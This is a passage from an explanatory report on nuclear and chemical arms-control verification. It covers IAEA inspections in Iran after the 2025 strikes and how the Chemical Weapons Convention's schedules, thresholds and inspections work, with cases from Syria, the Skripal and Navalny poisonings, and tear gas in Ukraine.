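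Inspectors are not checking the cylinders, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence of whether anyone has emptied them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that Grossi said in October there were no signs of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. This makes renewed enrichment at those plants less likely, but it has little bearing on the cylinders, which could be anywhere.

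A finding of this kind can still have legal consequences. Under article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the agency's board may report Iran to the UN Security Council, without proof of diversion, if the agency cannot verify that there has been none. The board made that finding on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, because of older questions about undeclared material. It referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

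By the end of November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief repeated his refusal.

### Correct and complete

Suppose a state declares ten cylinders of uranium. If inspectors find all ten, with the contents the state described, the declaration is correct. If the state also has an eleventh cylinder in a tunnel and never declared it, the declaration is still correct but incomplete. The accounts will balance, with zero material unaccounted for (MUF), because they never included the eleventh cylinder. The same would be true of a register of data centres that left one out.

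Iran has declared that the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant exists but has disclosed almost nothing else about it. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025 and agreed to an immediate inspection. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when the bombing began. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the plant had been attacked, without saying whether it held any nuclear material.

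Seventeen months after the declaration, Iran had still not let inspectors visit the plant or see its design, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, and *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025), from the Washington-based Institute for Science and International Security, took a similar view of where Iran meant to put it.

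So the plant is on Iran's list of 22 declared facilities, but inspectors have no description of it to check for correctness. They also cannot rule out that it contains uranium or centrifuges missing from every other list. This matters more because so much of the enrichment of the 60% stock is already done that a fairly small plant could do the rest. Even a perfect recount of the 440.9 kg would not reveal undeclared uranium at the plant.

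The plant became known so late partly because Iran and the agency disagree about when a state must disclose a new facility. The older rule normally required a state to send design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The newer rule, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the newer rule in February 2021, but the agency says Iran accepted it in 2003 and cannot drop it on its own.

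Older cases in Iran are clearer examples of an incomplete declaration. In a May 2025 assessment, the IAEA described four locations where Iran had carried out nuclear activities and kept materials without declaring them. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the assessment contained clear evidence of violations but none of a current illicit programme. Weighing material at the declared plants would not have exposed those locations, which is why the IAEA's board has asked Iran for assurance that its declarations are both correct and complete.

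### Looking beyond the declared material

The agency's main legal tool for checking that a state's declarations are complete is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its ordinary safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, a state declares its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its workshops for centrifuge parts, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit such places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples. The agency calls these visits complementary access.

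Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and again for some years before February 2021. Since February 2021, Iran has sent no updated declarations under it, and inspectors have made no complementary visits. Inspectors have also had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, so they don't know how many it has. They couldn't have worked out the number from the uranium accounts, because a centrifuge that has never held uranium does not appear in a material balance.

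The agency also evaluates each state as a whole. Its analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite pictures, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments, and look for inconsistencies. If a country has imported far more specialised carbon fibre than its declared centrifuges need, the agency should ask where the rest went. Analysts also work out how the state could obtain material for a weapon, and inspectors concentrate on the steps they most need to see. In Iran, the obvious route is to enrich the 60% uranium further in a small plant, but inspectors can't see the uranium or such a plant.

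These methods affect how much the agency can conclude. It may eventually conclude that all nuclear material in a state with a protocol in force is in peaceful use, but for a state without one, its conclusion covers only declared material. The agency cannot now reach even this narrower conclusion for Iran. It has also written that it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material there until Iran applies the protocol.

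The protocol gives inspectors a better chance of noticing hidden activity, but they still cannot establish by counting that a state's declaration is complete. They can visit a hundred buildings and not know about another. Analysts have to judge how much weight to give each clue.

### Iran's reasons and the agency's reply

Iran mainly argues that normal inspections cannot take place under attack or the threat of it. In February 2026 it told the agency that such inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In a letter of 3 November it cited continuing threats by the US president against its nuclear facilities, but affirmed its commitment to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed. A deputy foreign minister said later that month that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

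Iran also blames the agency. Its envoy argued that holding Iran responsible for the interruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. Iran also worries that information from inspections could reach its enemies. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, and Iran asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential.

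The agency replies that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances or make cooperation depend on the removal of threats. It accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered to discuss procedures that take account of Iran's security. Grossi has suggested gradual steps towards normal inspections and promised to protect confidential information. On the first day of the bombing he also said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and cited resolutions under which such attacks violate international law, but Eslami apparently doesn't regard this as a condemnation.

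The danger to inspectors is a good reason to delay a visit to a bombed tunnel, but a weaker one for withholding paperwork. The agency offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, and Iran still did not provide the design. Inspectors have also worked at Bushehr since Iran reported attacks there in March and April 2026.

Iran's worry about information is harder to answer, because an exact list of cylinders and their locations would help someone plan an air strike. Israel attacked the day after the board's finding of June 2025, and the second war began the day after the IAEA's report of 27 February 2026. The timing does not show that the agency's work led to either attack or that inspectors passed on any secrets. But a government that expects more bombing has a reason to keep the locations secret even if it has diverted nothing, and the agency's promise of confidentiality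 may not be enough to persuade it to disclose them.

### What a recount could settle

Suppose Iran opened the sites and inspectors found 400 kg of the 60% uranium. The shortfall would be 40.9 kg, containing about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, or almost exactly one significant quantity. Because the earlier count was precise, inspectors would know the size of the shortfall to within their measurement errors and the 8 kg they had never verified. But it would be the same size whether an explosion had burst some cylinders, rock had buried them, or someone had driven them away, so inspectors could not infer the cause from it.

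To tell these apart, inspectors would have to look for uranium in the rubble, question the staff and try to match any movements with old satellite pictures. They would know from the earlier count how much they were looking for and when they could stop, but they would also need access to the tunnels. Even if they found every kilogram, they would still have to inspect the Isfahan plant and find out how many centrifuges Iran has.

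## Declaring and inspecting the chemicals on the treaty's lists

Companies report to their governments what they have done with the industrial chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) covers. The governments pass the reports to the OPCW, and inspectors visit some of the plants to check them. The treaty doesn't require a precise count of these chemicals, and nobody has one. By comparison, nuclear inspectors know to within a few kilograms how much 60% enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025.

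An imaginary ink maker uses 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a liquid that dissolves dyes. Textile dyers use it too, according to the OPCW. But thiodiglycol is also a precursor of mustard gas, meaning a chemical that can be used to make the gas, so the drafters put it on one of the treaty's lists.

### What is on the three schedules

When negotiators assign a chemical to a schedule, they consider how useful it would be for weapons and how much of it industry makes for lawful purposes. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, from the Indian government office that administers the convention, gives the criteria in full.

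Schedule 1 covers chemicals that pose a high risk and have little or no lawful use, such as sarin, mustard gas and ricin. A chemical may belong there because a state has developed, made, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, because it closely resembles a listed agent, because it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or because it is only one production step away from a listed agent.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists toxic chemicals that could serve as weapons, and part B lists precursors. The treaty text published by the OPCW lists thiodiglycol in part B.

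The chemicals in Schedule 3 also pose a risk, but industry may make them in bulk. Phosgene was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Triethanolamine, a chemical weapons precursor, goes into cosmetics and cement.

Negotiators must consider these criteria, but a chemical that meets some of them is not automatically listed. Chlorine seems to fit Schedule 3, but the parties have never listed it. The ban also covers unlisted chemicals, so it applied to the Novichok nerve agents even before the parties added them to Schedule 1 in 2019.

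### Which thresholds the ink maker crosses

The main limit on Schedule 1 chemicals is that each country in the treaty may hold no more than 1 tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it.

For everything else, the thresholds apply to what a plant does in a year. The Schedule 2 figures below come from the US government's copy of the treaty's detailed rules on declarations and inspections, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. NACWC's *Thresholds* lists the inspection levels for the other groups.

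| Chemicals | Activity that counts | Declaration above | Inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Holding or acquiring | National ceiling of 1 tonne, with separate rules for each facility | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk (only BZ, an incapacitating agent) | Making, processing or consuming | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Making, processing or consuming | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
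| Schedule 2, part B (includes thiodiglycol) | Making, processing or consuming | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Making | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Making | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| All unlisted organic chemicals together | Making | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The ink maker's 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol is far above the declaration level and just above the inspection level. It mixes the thiodiglycol into ink without turning it into another chemical, which the treaty calls processing. Processing counts towards these levels for Schedule 2 chemicals but not for Schedule 3 chemicals. A factory could buy and use thousands of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical without having to declare its site, because only producers must do so.

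The company can't escape inspection by cutting back for a year. A Schedule 2 plant stays open to inspection if it exceeded the level in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to exceed it in the next. If the ink maker used 12 tonnes in 2026 and 9 tonnes a year from then on, inspectors could still come until the end of 2029. The company could avoid inspection, at least on paper, by dividing the work between sites. If twelve separate workshops used exactly 1 tonne each, it wouldn't have to declare any of them, because the duty starts above 1 tonne.

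### Why the levels are so far apart

The highest declaration threshold in the table, 200 tonnes, is 200,000 times the lowest, 1 kg. This is partly because BZ is more dangerous by weight than an ordinary organic chemical, but the size of the lawful trade matters at least as much. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to handle BZ, so a 1 kg threshold creates little paperwork, and any plant that crosses it is worth inspecting. The same threshold for phosgene would cover practically every producer, and inspectors would find that most of them supply the plastics industry.

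The rules for unlisted organic chemicals show the same compromise. "Organic" here covers nearly all carbon compounds, including most medicines, pesticides and plastics ingredients. Governments don't need to declare plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. For other plants, the declaration threshold is 200 tonnes, falling to 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many known warfare agents. A plant that routinely handles these elements is likely to have some of the equipment and experience useful to a weapons programme.

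The 1-tonne level for thiodiglycol determines only when a government must file a declaration, and the 10-tonne level determines when inspectors may come to check it. Unlike the significant quantity (SQ) for plutonium, these tonnages are not based on how much material a weapon might need. The annex applies the same levels to every precursor in part B, although the amount needed to make a given quantity of weapon would differ from one to another. The 1-tonne ceiling for Schedule 1 does not mark a safe amount either, since a tonne of sarin would be a formidable arsenal.

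The two systems also treat quantities below their thresholds differently. A nuclear operator under safeguards normally has to account for plutonium in grams, even if the plant holds much less than 8 kg. An ink maker that used 900 kg of thiodiglycol a year would not have to declare its plant.

### What the company declares

The company sends its figures to a national authority, which combines them with those of other companies and submits them to the OPCW. The declaration for the past year is due within 90 days of the year's end. Britain submitted its 2024 declaration on 18 March 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. A separate declaration of plans for the coming year is due 60 days before that year begins, and the government must report any additional activity at least five days before it starts.

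The ink maker's declaration gives the owner, the address and the building where the work takes place. It records whether the plant handles only thiodiglycol or serves several purposes, and whether it does anything else with the chemical, such as storing it. It identifies the chemical by name, structural formula and registry number, and gives the 12 tonnes processed and any amounts the site imported or exported. The forecast for next year must also include the periods when the company expects to do the work.

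The declaration must also state a purpose. If the site processes the chemical itself, the company specifies the type of product, in this case ink. If the company sells some of the chemical, it states whether the buyer is another manufacturer, a trader or someone else. The convention applies a purpose test throughout, and here the company declares the purpose on a form alongside a quantity, so inspectors can compare the two.

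Once the thiodiglycol is in the ink, the treaty's controls mostly stop applying to it. Governments generally do not have to declare mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical, unless someone could easily recover enough of it to pose a risk. Since April 2000, parties to the treaty have not been allowed to supply Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it, so the company may not resell a drum of thiodiglycol to a buyer in Egypt. But the rule exempts consumer goods packaged for retail sale, so the company may send pens there in any quantity.

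### What inspectors check

A newly declared plant above the inspection level should have its first visit within a year. The OPCW chooses a date the company cannot predict and tells the government at least 48 hours before the team reaches the site. A visit may last up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and no site receives more than two of these inspections in a calendar year.

On the first visit, the inspectors assess how much risk the plant poses, which affects how often they return. They consider how toxic the chemicals and products are, how much the site usually stores, and how easily someone could convert it to make toxic chemicals or fill containers with them. They would probably rate a plant that only blends liquids as a low risk for conversion. The inspectors also draft an agreement with the government on how later visits will work.

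The inspectors check that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that the declared quantities are right and that nobody has diverted the Schedule 2 chemical to a banned purpose. In the ink plant, they can follow the thiodiglycol from the delivery bay to the storage tank, along the pipes and valves to the mixing vessels, and on to the waste tanks and the rejected batches. They look at the vessels from the outside, and they take samples to check for undeclared listed chemicals. To enter another part of the site, they may have to accept limits that protect trade secrets.

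Much of the work is comparing records. Suppose the company had 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol in its tank on 1 January, bought 13 tonnes during the year and had 3 tonnes left on 31 December:

2 + 13 − 3 = 12 tonnes used

If the ink is 20% thiodiglycol, 12 tonnes of the chemical should have made 60 tonnes of ink. If the production records show only 50 tonnes of ink, the company has to explain what happened to the other 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol. It may have thrown away some bad batches, in which case there should be waste records.

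This resembles the calculation of material unaccounted for (MUF) at a plutonium plant, but the standard of proof is much lower. The annex doesn't specify how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect, or with what probability. Most of the figures come from the company's invoices and batch sheets. No seals or cameras monitor the chemicals between visits, so inspectors start again from the records when they return.

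Before the inspectors leave, the team leader and a government representative sign the preliminary findings. In India, the final report follows within ten days for comment, and the authorities treat it as confidential, according to the NACWC.

### What they cannot conclude

After a clean inspection, the OPCW can say that the plant's activities matched its declaration and that the inspectors found no undeclared scheduled chemicals where they looked. It can't say much about the rest of the year. If a supplier had delivered another 5 tonnes without an invoice, and the company had moved them elsewhere, both the tank and the accounts would look normal. To find the extra delivery, someone would have to examine the supplier's books, possibly in another country. The samples also might not reveal a poison that isn't on the schedules, since the inspectors take them to look for scheduled chemicals.

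The 3 tonnes left in the tank are lawful because the company intends to make ink with them. The mixing vessels, customer orders and years of ink production that inspectors can see all support that explanation. But inspectors can't observe what the company intends to do next year, and the liquid would be the same even if the owner had decided to use it for something else.

The OPCW cannot detect a diversion just by adding up national totals. Each government declares how much of every Schedule 2 chemical its industry made, processed, consumed, imported and exported. To calculate a balance, the OPCW would also need the stock at the start and end of the year, which the annex does not require governments to report. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the national totals also leave out consumption. No one calculates a worldwide balance for any of these chemicals.

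OPCW staff compare each country's declared exports with the imports its customers declare, and the figures often differ. If one country reports selling 40 tonnes and the other reports buying 28, the missing 12 tonnes may have been at sea on 31 December. Governments have also disagreed about whether to count mixtures and what "import" means, and some have confused their units of weight. The OPCW writes to both governments and encourages them to resolve the difference. This may improve the statistics, but a gap of 12 tonnes has so many innocent explanations that it is weak evidence of wrongdoing, even though the ink maker's entire annual supply could go missing within a gap that size.

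### Plants that can switch products

One criticism of the schedules is that they cover chemicals, while equipment might matter more to a weapons programme. Makers of medicines and pesticides often use multipurpose plants, where the same reactors produce different chemicals at different times. Such a plant might never make or use a listed chemical in normal business but still be able to make one if its owner or government decided to.

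The reply is that the drafters created the category of unlisted organic chemicals for this reason. The UK government (2016) tells British companies that plants making these chemicals are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a paper for a UN conference on the Middle East, says they may be capable of making weapons-related materials. These plants have received most of the industry inspections in recent years.

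This answers the claim that the treaty ignores flexible plants, but not the whole criticism. A plant enters the category because of its tonnage, not its versatility. A factory that makes 150 tonnes a year of assorted drug ingredients in adaptable equipment can fall below the threshold, provided it makes no more than 30 tonnes of any one chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, while a large single-product plant that would be hard to convert can be well above it. Governments also report less about these sites, giving production only in broad ranges, and an inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours instead of 96. A threshold based on equipment might identify the worrying plants better, but officials would have to judge each plant's design, which is harder than reading a production total.

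### How many inspections, and who pays

Inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They went to 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 plants, 10 Schedule 3 plants and 130 plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore the usual pre-pandemic level.

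The OPCW (2025) reported that 88 countries had declared plants or activities for 2023 by the end of 2024, 68 of them on time. Thousands of sites are open to inspection, so many of them are likely to go years between visits. Inspectors carried out 4,891 industry inspections between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and August 2025.

All these visits are to places that a government has declared. For an undeclared site, any party that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. OPCW staff hold exercises for challenge inspections, but by October 2025 no party had ever requested one. A government may be reluctant to reveal how it learned of a site, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass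 the accuser and give the suspect a clean report. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it is probably weak because no party has used this power in 28 years.

Syria shows how long a false declaration can go uncorrected. It joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all the weapons it had declared, but could never confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. The OPCW's access improved after the Assad government fell in December 2024. In January 2026, an OPCW team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. In March, 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about the declaration were still open, and more than 100 locations might have been part of the weapons programme.

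The OPCW calls Syria its most complex and resource-intensive task, and by the end of 2026 the organisation was short of money. In March the director-general had warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent some of the year's industry inspections. On 23 November his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told the parties that about €20 million in contributions for 2026, some 25% of the budget, had not arrived. She had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, the Russian state news agency TASS (2026) reported.

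The United States accounts for much of the gap. By October it had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to the weapons expert Greg Koblentz, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). That left €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the shortfall if the United States paid nothing more before Dallafior spoke. The OPCW had also used up an €8 million reserve. Dallafior warned that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless the missing contributions arrived, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

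Governments must still declare chemicals when inspections are paused. The ink maker's government would have to report the 12 tonnes by 31 March 2027, but the OPCW might have no money to send inspectors.

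## Poisons that were on no list

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) determine which chemicals an ink maker has to declare, but Article II defines which chemicals are weapons. Its definition, the general-purpose criterion, doesn't name any chemicals. Attackers have repeatedly used poisons that were on no schedule at the time, so the best-known recent cases have depended on this definition.

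### The definition, part by part

The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, defines every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. A chemical that fails either condition is a weapon even if nobody uses it.

A chemical counts as toxic here if its chemical action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. The definition mentions no dose, so it covers nicotine and many ordinary medicines as well as chlorine. It applies to chemicals of any origin. It does not cover petrol in a fire bomb, which kills by heat, or a weedkiller that harms only plants.

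Since so many substances are toxic, whether one counts as a chemical weapon usually depends on its purpose. The treaty permits industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities. It also permits protective work, such as testing gas masks, and law enforcement, including riot control. Armed forces may use toxic chemicals for military purposes that don't rely on poisoning anyone, so an army can store tonnes of poisonous rocket fuel if it means to burn it in rockets. The U.S. government gives fuels, lubricants and cleaning products as examples of these military uses.

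The same American commentary illustrates the requirement about type. Catching escaped prisoners is law enforcement, a permitted purpose, but the police may not use nerve gas to do it.

How much of a chemical it is reasonable to hold depends on the user. Suppose a waterworks treats 50,000 cubic metres of water a day and adds 2 grams of chlorine to each cubic metre. It uses 100 kg of chlorine a day, so a stock of 3 tonnes will last a month. A stock of 500 tonnes would last almost 14 years, and the manager would have to explain why it was needed. An amount can be too large for its stated purpose, but a small amount proves very little, because a research laboratory and an assassin might both want a few milligrams of nerve agent.

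The definition also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for direct use with those munitions and devices. Each item counts separately, so an empty shell designed for nerve gas is a chemical weapon by itself. An ordinary gun that could fire the shell is not covered, because it wasn't specifically designed for that use. Design is easier to judge than intention because engineers can examine the object.

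Article II doesn't specify who has to prove the purpose. Read literally, it treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless an exception applies, so the holder would have to justify having it. But companies declare their purposes only for some listed chemicals, so in practice the accuser usually has to show that the purpose was prohibited. To name a culprit after an attack in Syria, OPCW investigators need "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court normally requires.

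### Chlorine cylinders in Syria

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it had to give up its chemical weapons but could keep chlorine for purifying water. Under the treaty's definition, a cylinder of that chlorine became a chemical weapon as soon as someone set it aside to drop on people.

In April 2018 two yellow industrial cylinders hit apartment buildings in Douma, near Damascus. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped them and that chlorine from the cylinders had killed 43 people. The Assad government denied it, and Russia claimed that the government's opponents had staged the scene.

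The same team has since reported on an older attack, at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. In March 2026 the OPCW told its Executive Council that the investigators had reasonable grounds to believe that a military helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder onto a system of caves. The attack injured 35 people and affected dozens more. An earlier OPCW mission had identified the object as an industrial chlorine cylinder. Syria's new government gave the investigators access to the country and to documents, but they published their finding more than nine years after the attack.

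Purpose was easy to judge in both cases, because chlorine has legitimate uses, such as purifying water, but none that would explain dropping it from a helicopter. It was harder for the investigators to establish what the cylinders contained, how they reached the ground and who controlled the aircraft. The purpose criterion is much easier to apply after an attack than before one, but by then the ban has failed to protect the victims.

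### Novichok before and after the lists

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in the English city of Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Somebody had put a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, on the front door handle of his house. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied any involvement.

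No schedule listed the agent in 2018, but it was still a banned weapon. Pearson (2002) had made this point about the Novichoks in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, after a workshop of 41 specialists in Bratislava. He wrote that the Novichoks were not a gap in the treaty, since the schedules were never intended to be comprehensive and never could be.

Governments still had good reasons to list the Novichok agents, because listing brings declarations and inspections and gives customs officers something definite to check. In November 2019, about twenty months after the Salisbury attack, the parties agreed to add them to Schedule 1, the first time they had extended the schedules.

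The new entries were soon incomplete. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and doctors later treated him in Berlin. The OPCW (2020) reported that his blood and urine contained traces of a nerve agent that was structurally similar to two of the new groups in Schedule 1 but was not on the schedule. The general-purpose criterion covered the agent anyway, because it was toxic and poisoning a politician is not a permitted purpose. Under a treaty that banned only listed chemicals, lawyers would have had to argue about whether the resemblance was close enough.

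### Epibatidine

Navalny recovered, went back to Russia and died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russian officials said he had felt ill after a walk and lost consciousness. Two years later, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) describes it as a toxin found in South American frogs but not naturally in Russia.

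The five governments said the presence of epibatidine was conclusively confirmed, but called it only "highly likely" that the chemical killed Navalny. They based that judgment on its toxicity and his reported symptoms. They blamed Russia because he died in its custody, which gave it the opportunity, and because they believed it also had the means and the motive.

The poison, epibatidine, probably came from a laboratory rather than a frog, according to DW's *The frog poison that killed Alexei Navalny likely lab-made* (2026). Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, told the Executive Council in March 2026 that chemists had been able to make it since the 1990s. They hoped to develop painkillers from it but gave up because the gap between a useful dose and a dangerous one was too small. Arias also said it was more toxic than VX, a nerve agent in Schedule 1.

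Russia replied partly with a legal argument. Its envoy said that epibatidine falls outside the CWC, so the OPCW cannot consider it, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. On this view toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, belong only to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The BWC does ban toxins that have no peaceful justification. But the CWC also covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", and its Schedule 1 lists two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. A toxin weapon therefore breaks both treaties, as Arias concluded in a letter of 2 March. He added that the parties could also deal with the case under the BWC.

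Much depends on this apparently technical point. If Russia's reading prevailed, the case would fall to the BWC alone, which has no inspectorate.

Russia's argument about the evidence is harder to dismiss. In TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*, the envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, suggested that somebody could have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples in the West. He also complained that the five governments had not explained how they got the samples. According to Meduza's *Russia killed opposition leader Alexey Navalny using a rare dart frog toxin* (2026), citing the investigative outlet The Insider, the samples were smuggled out of Russia, and several laboratories independently got the same result.

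Agreement between laboratories makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show when the poison entered the samples. To establish that, outsiders would need a record of who had held the samples, or test results showing that a living body had begun to break the poison down. The joint statement contains neither. Tarabrin raised the possibility of tampering but offered no evidence of it. Russia controlled the prison, the body and the first medical examination, so it was in the best position to produce evidence of a natural death.

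The OPCW has settled less than either side wanted. Arias explained the law, circulated both sides' letters and left the matter to the member governments. His statement did not endorse the five governments' finding about the cause of death. In October 2026 the OPCW's staff proposed a network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* supported the proposal. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* reports that the Council then unanimously backed greater capacity for this work. Greater capacity should help with the next case, but it cannot restore an official record for samples that left Russia in secret.

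### Tear gas in a trench

Chlorine in a water pipe looks different from chlorine in a bomb, but a tear-gas grenade may look the same in a police van as on a drone over a trench. The convention defines a riot-control agent as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use such agents, but Article I forbids their use "as a method of warfare".

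Even when tear gas does no lasting harm itself, soldiers can use it to make other weapons more lethal. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of using it to drive troops out of trenches and buildings and then attacking them in the open.

On 17 November 2026 Ukraine sent the treaty's other parties a report on one such attack, near the village of Illinka in the Dnipropetrovsk region on 20 September 2024. Quell (2026) reports in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel which they say shows a drone dropping a tear-gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. Two OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed that samples from the scene contained CS, a common tear gas.

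According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, the Ukrainians also traced the grenade to a Russian state arms enterprise that mass-produces the type, and found that a military arsenal sends such grenades to units at the front. Judging purpose requires this sort of evidence. An army may keep tear gas for training, so a crate in an arsenal is ambiguous, but regular deliveries to combat units are much harder to explain as riot control.

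Russia denies using banned chemicals and accuses Ukraine of doing so. According to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026), Tarabrin claimed that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. His objection concerns the link to Russian forces and does not address the laboratory results. The OPCW's staff confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met the organisation's standards, but that does not amount to endorsing Ukraine's conclusion about who dropped the grenade. Ukraine, a party to the war, investigated its own case and also produced the count of more than 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which sent soldiers for medical care.

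OPCW staff had found CS in battlefield samples during three earlier visits to Ukraine. They have not named a culprit because their standing power to identify attackers covers only Syria, and elsewhere member governments must decide case by case. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot*. Russia had asked for an OPCW visit of its own in July 2025, and by March 2026 it and the OPCW were still discussing the legal and technical details.

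Even a well-run inspection system could not have prevented such an attack by counting grenades. Governments must tell the OPCW the name and formula of each chemical they hold for riot control, but the treaty doesn't require them to report how much they have. A police force might own thousands of canisters, and whether the treaty allows their use depends on where people use them and against whom.

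### Sedatives in the air

Some chemicals act on the brain and make people unconscious instead of irritating their eyes and lungs. In 2002 Pearson reported that specialists at a September workshop feared work on such "non-lethal weapons" could erode the treaty. The following month, Chechen militants seized more than 800 people in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into the building before storming it, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs.

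Ending a siege is law enforcement, so Russia had a permitted purpose, and it could point out that surgeons use similar drugs every day. The doubt is whether this type of chemical suits that purpose. An anaesthetist gives one patient a measured dose and watches the patient's breathing. In a theatre, someone beside an air vent may inhale several times as much as someone at the back, and nobody can adjust the dose for a child or a person with weak lungs. The same dosage problem had ruled out epibatidine as a painkiller.

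For almost twenty years the parties disagreed about whether the police could use aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. In December 2021 they voted by 85 to 10, with many abstentions, for an understanding that such use is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against. The decision did not affect tear gas or the use of these drugs in hospitals. It also dealt only with aerosols, so a government could argue that it does not apply to a tranquilliser dart.

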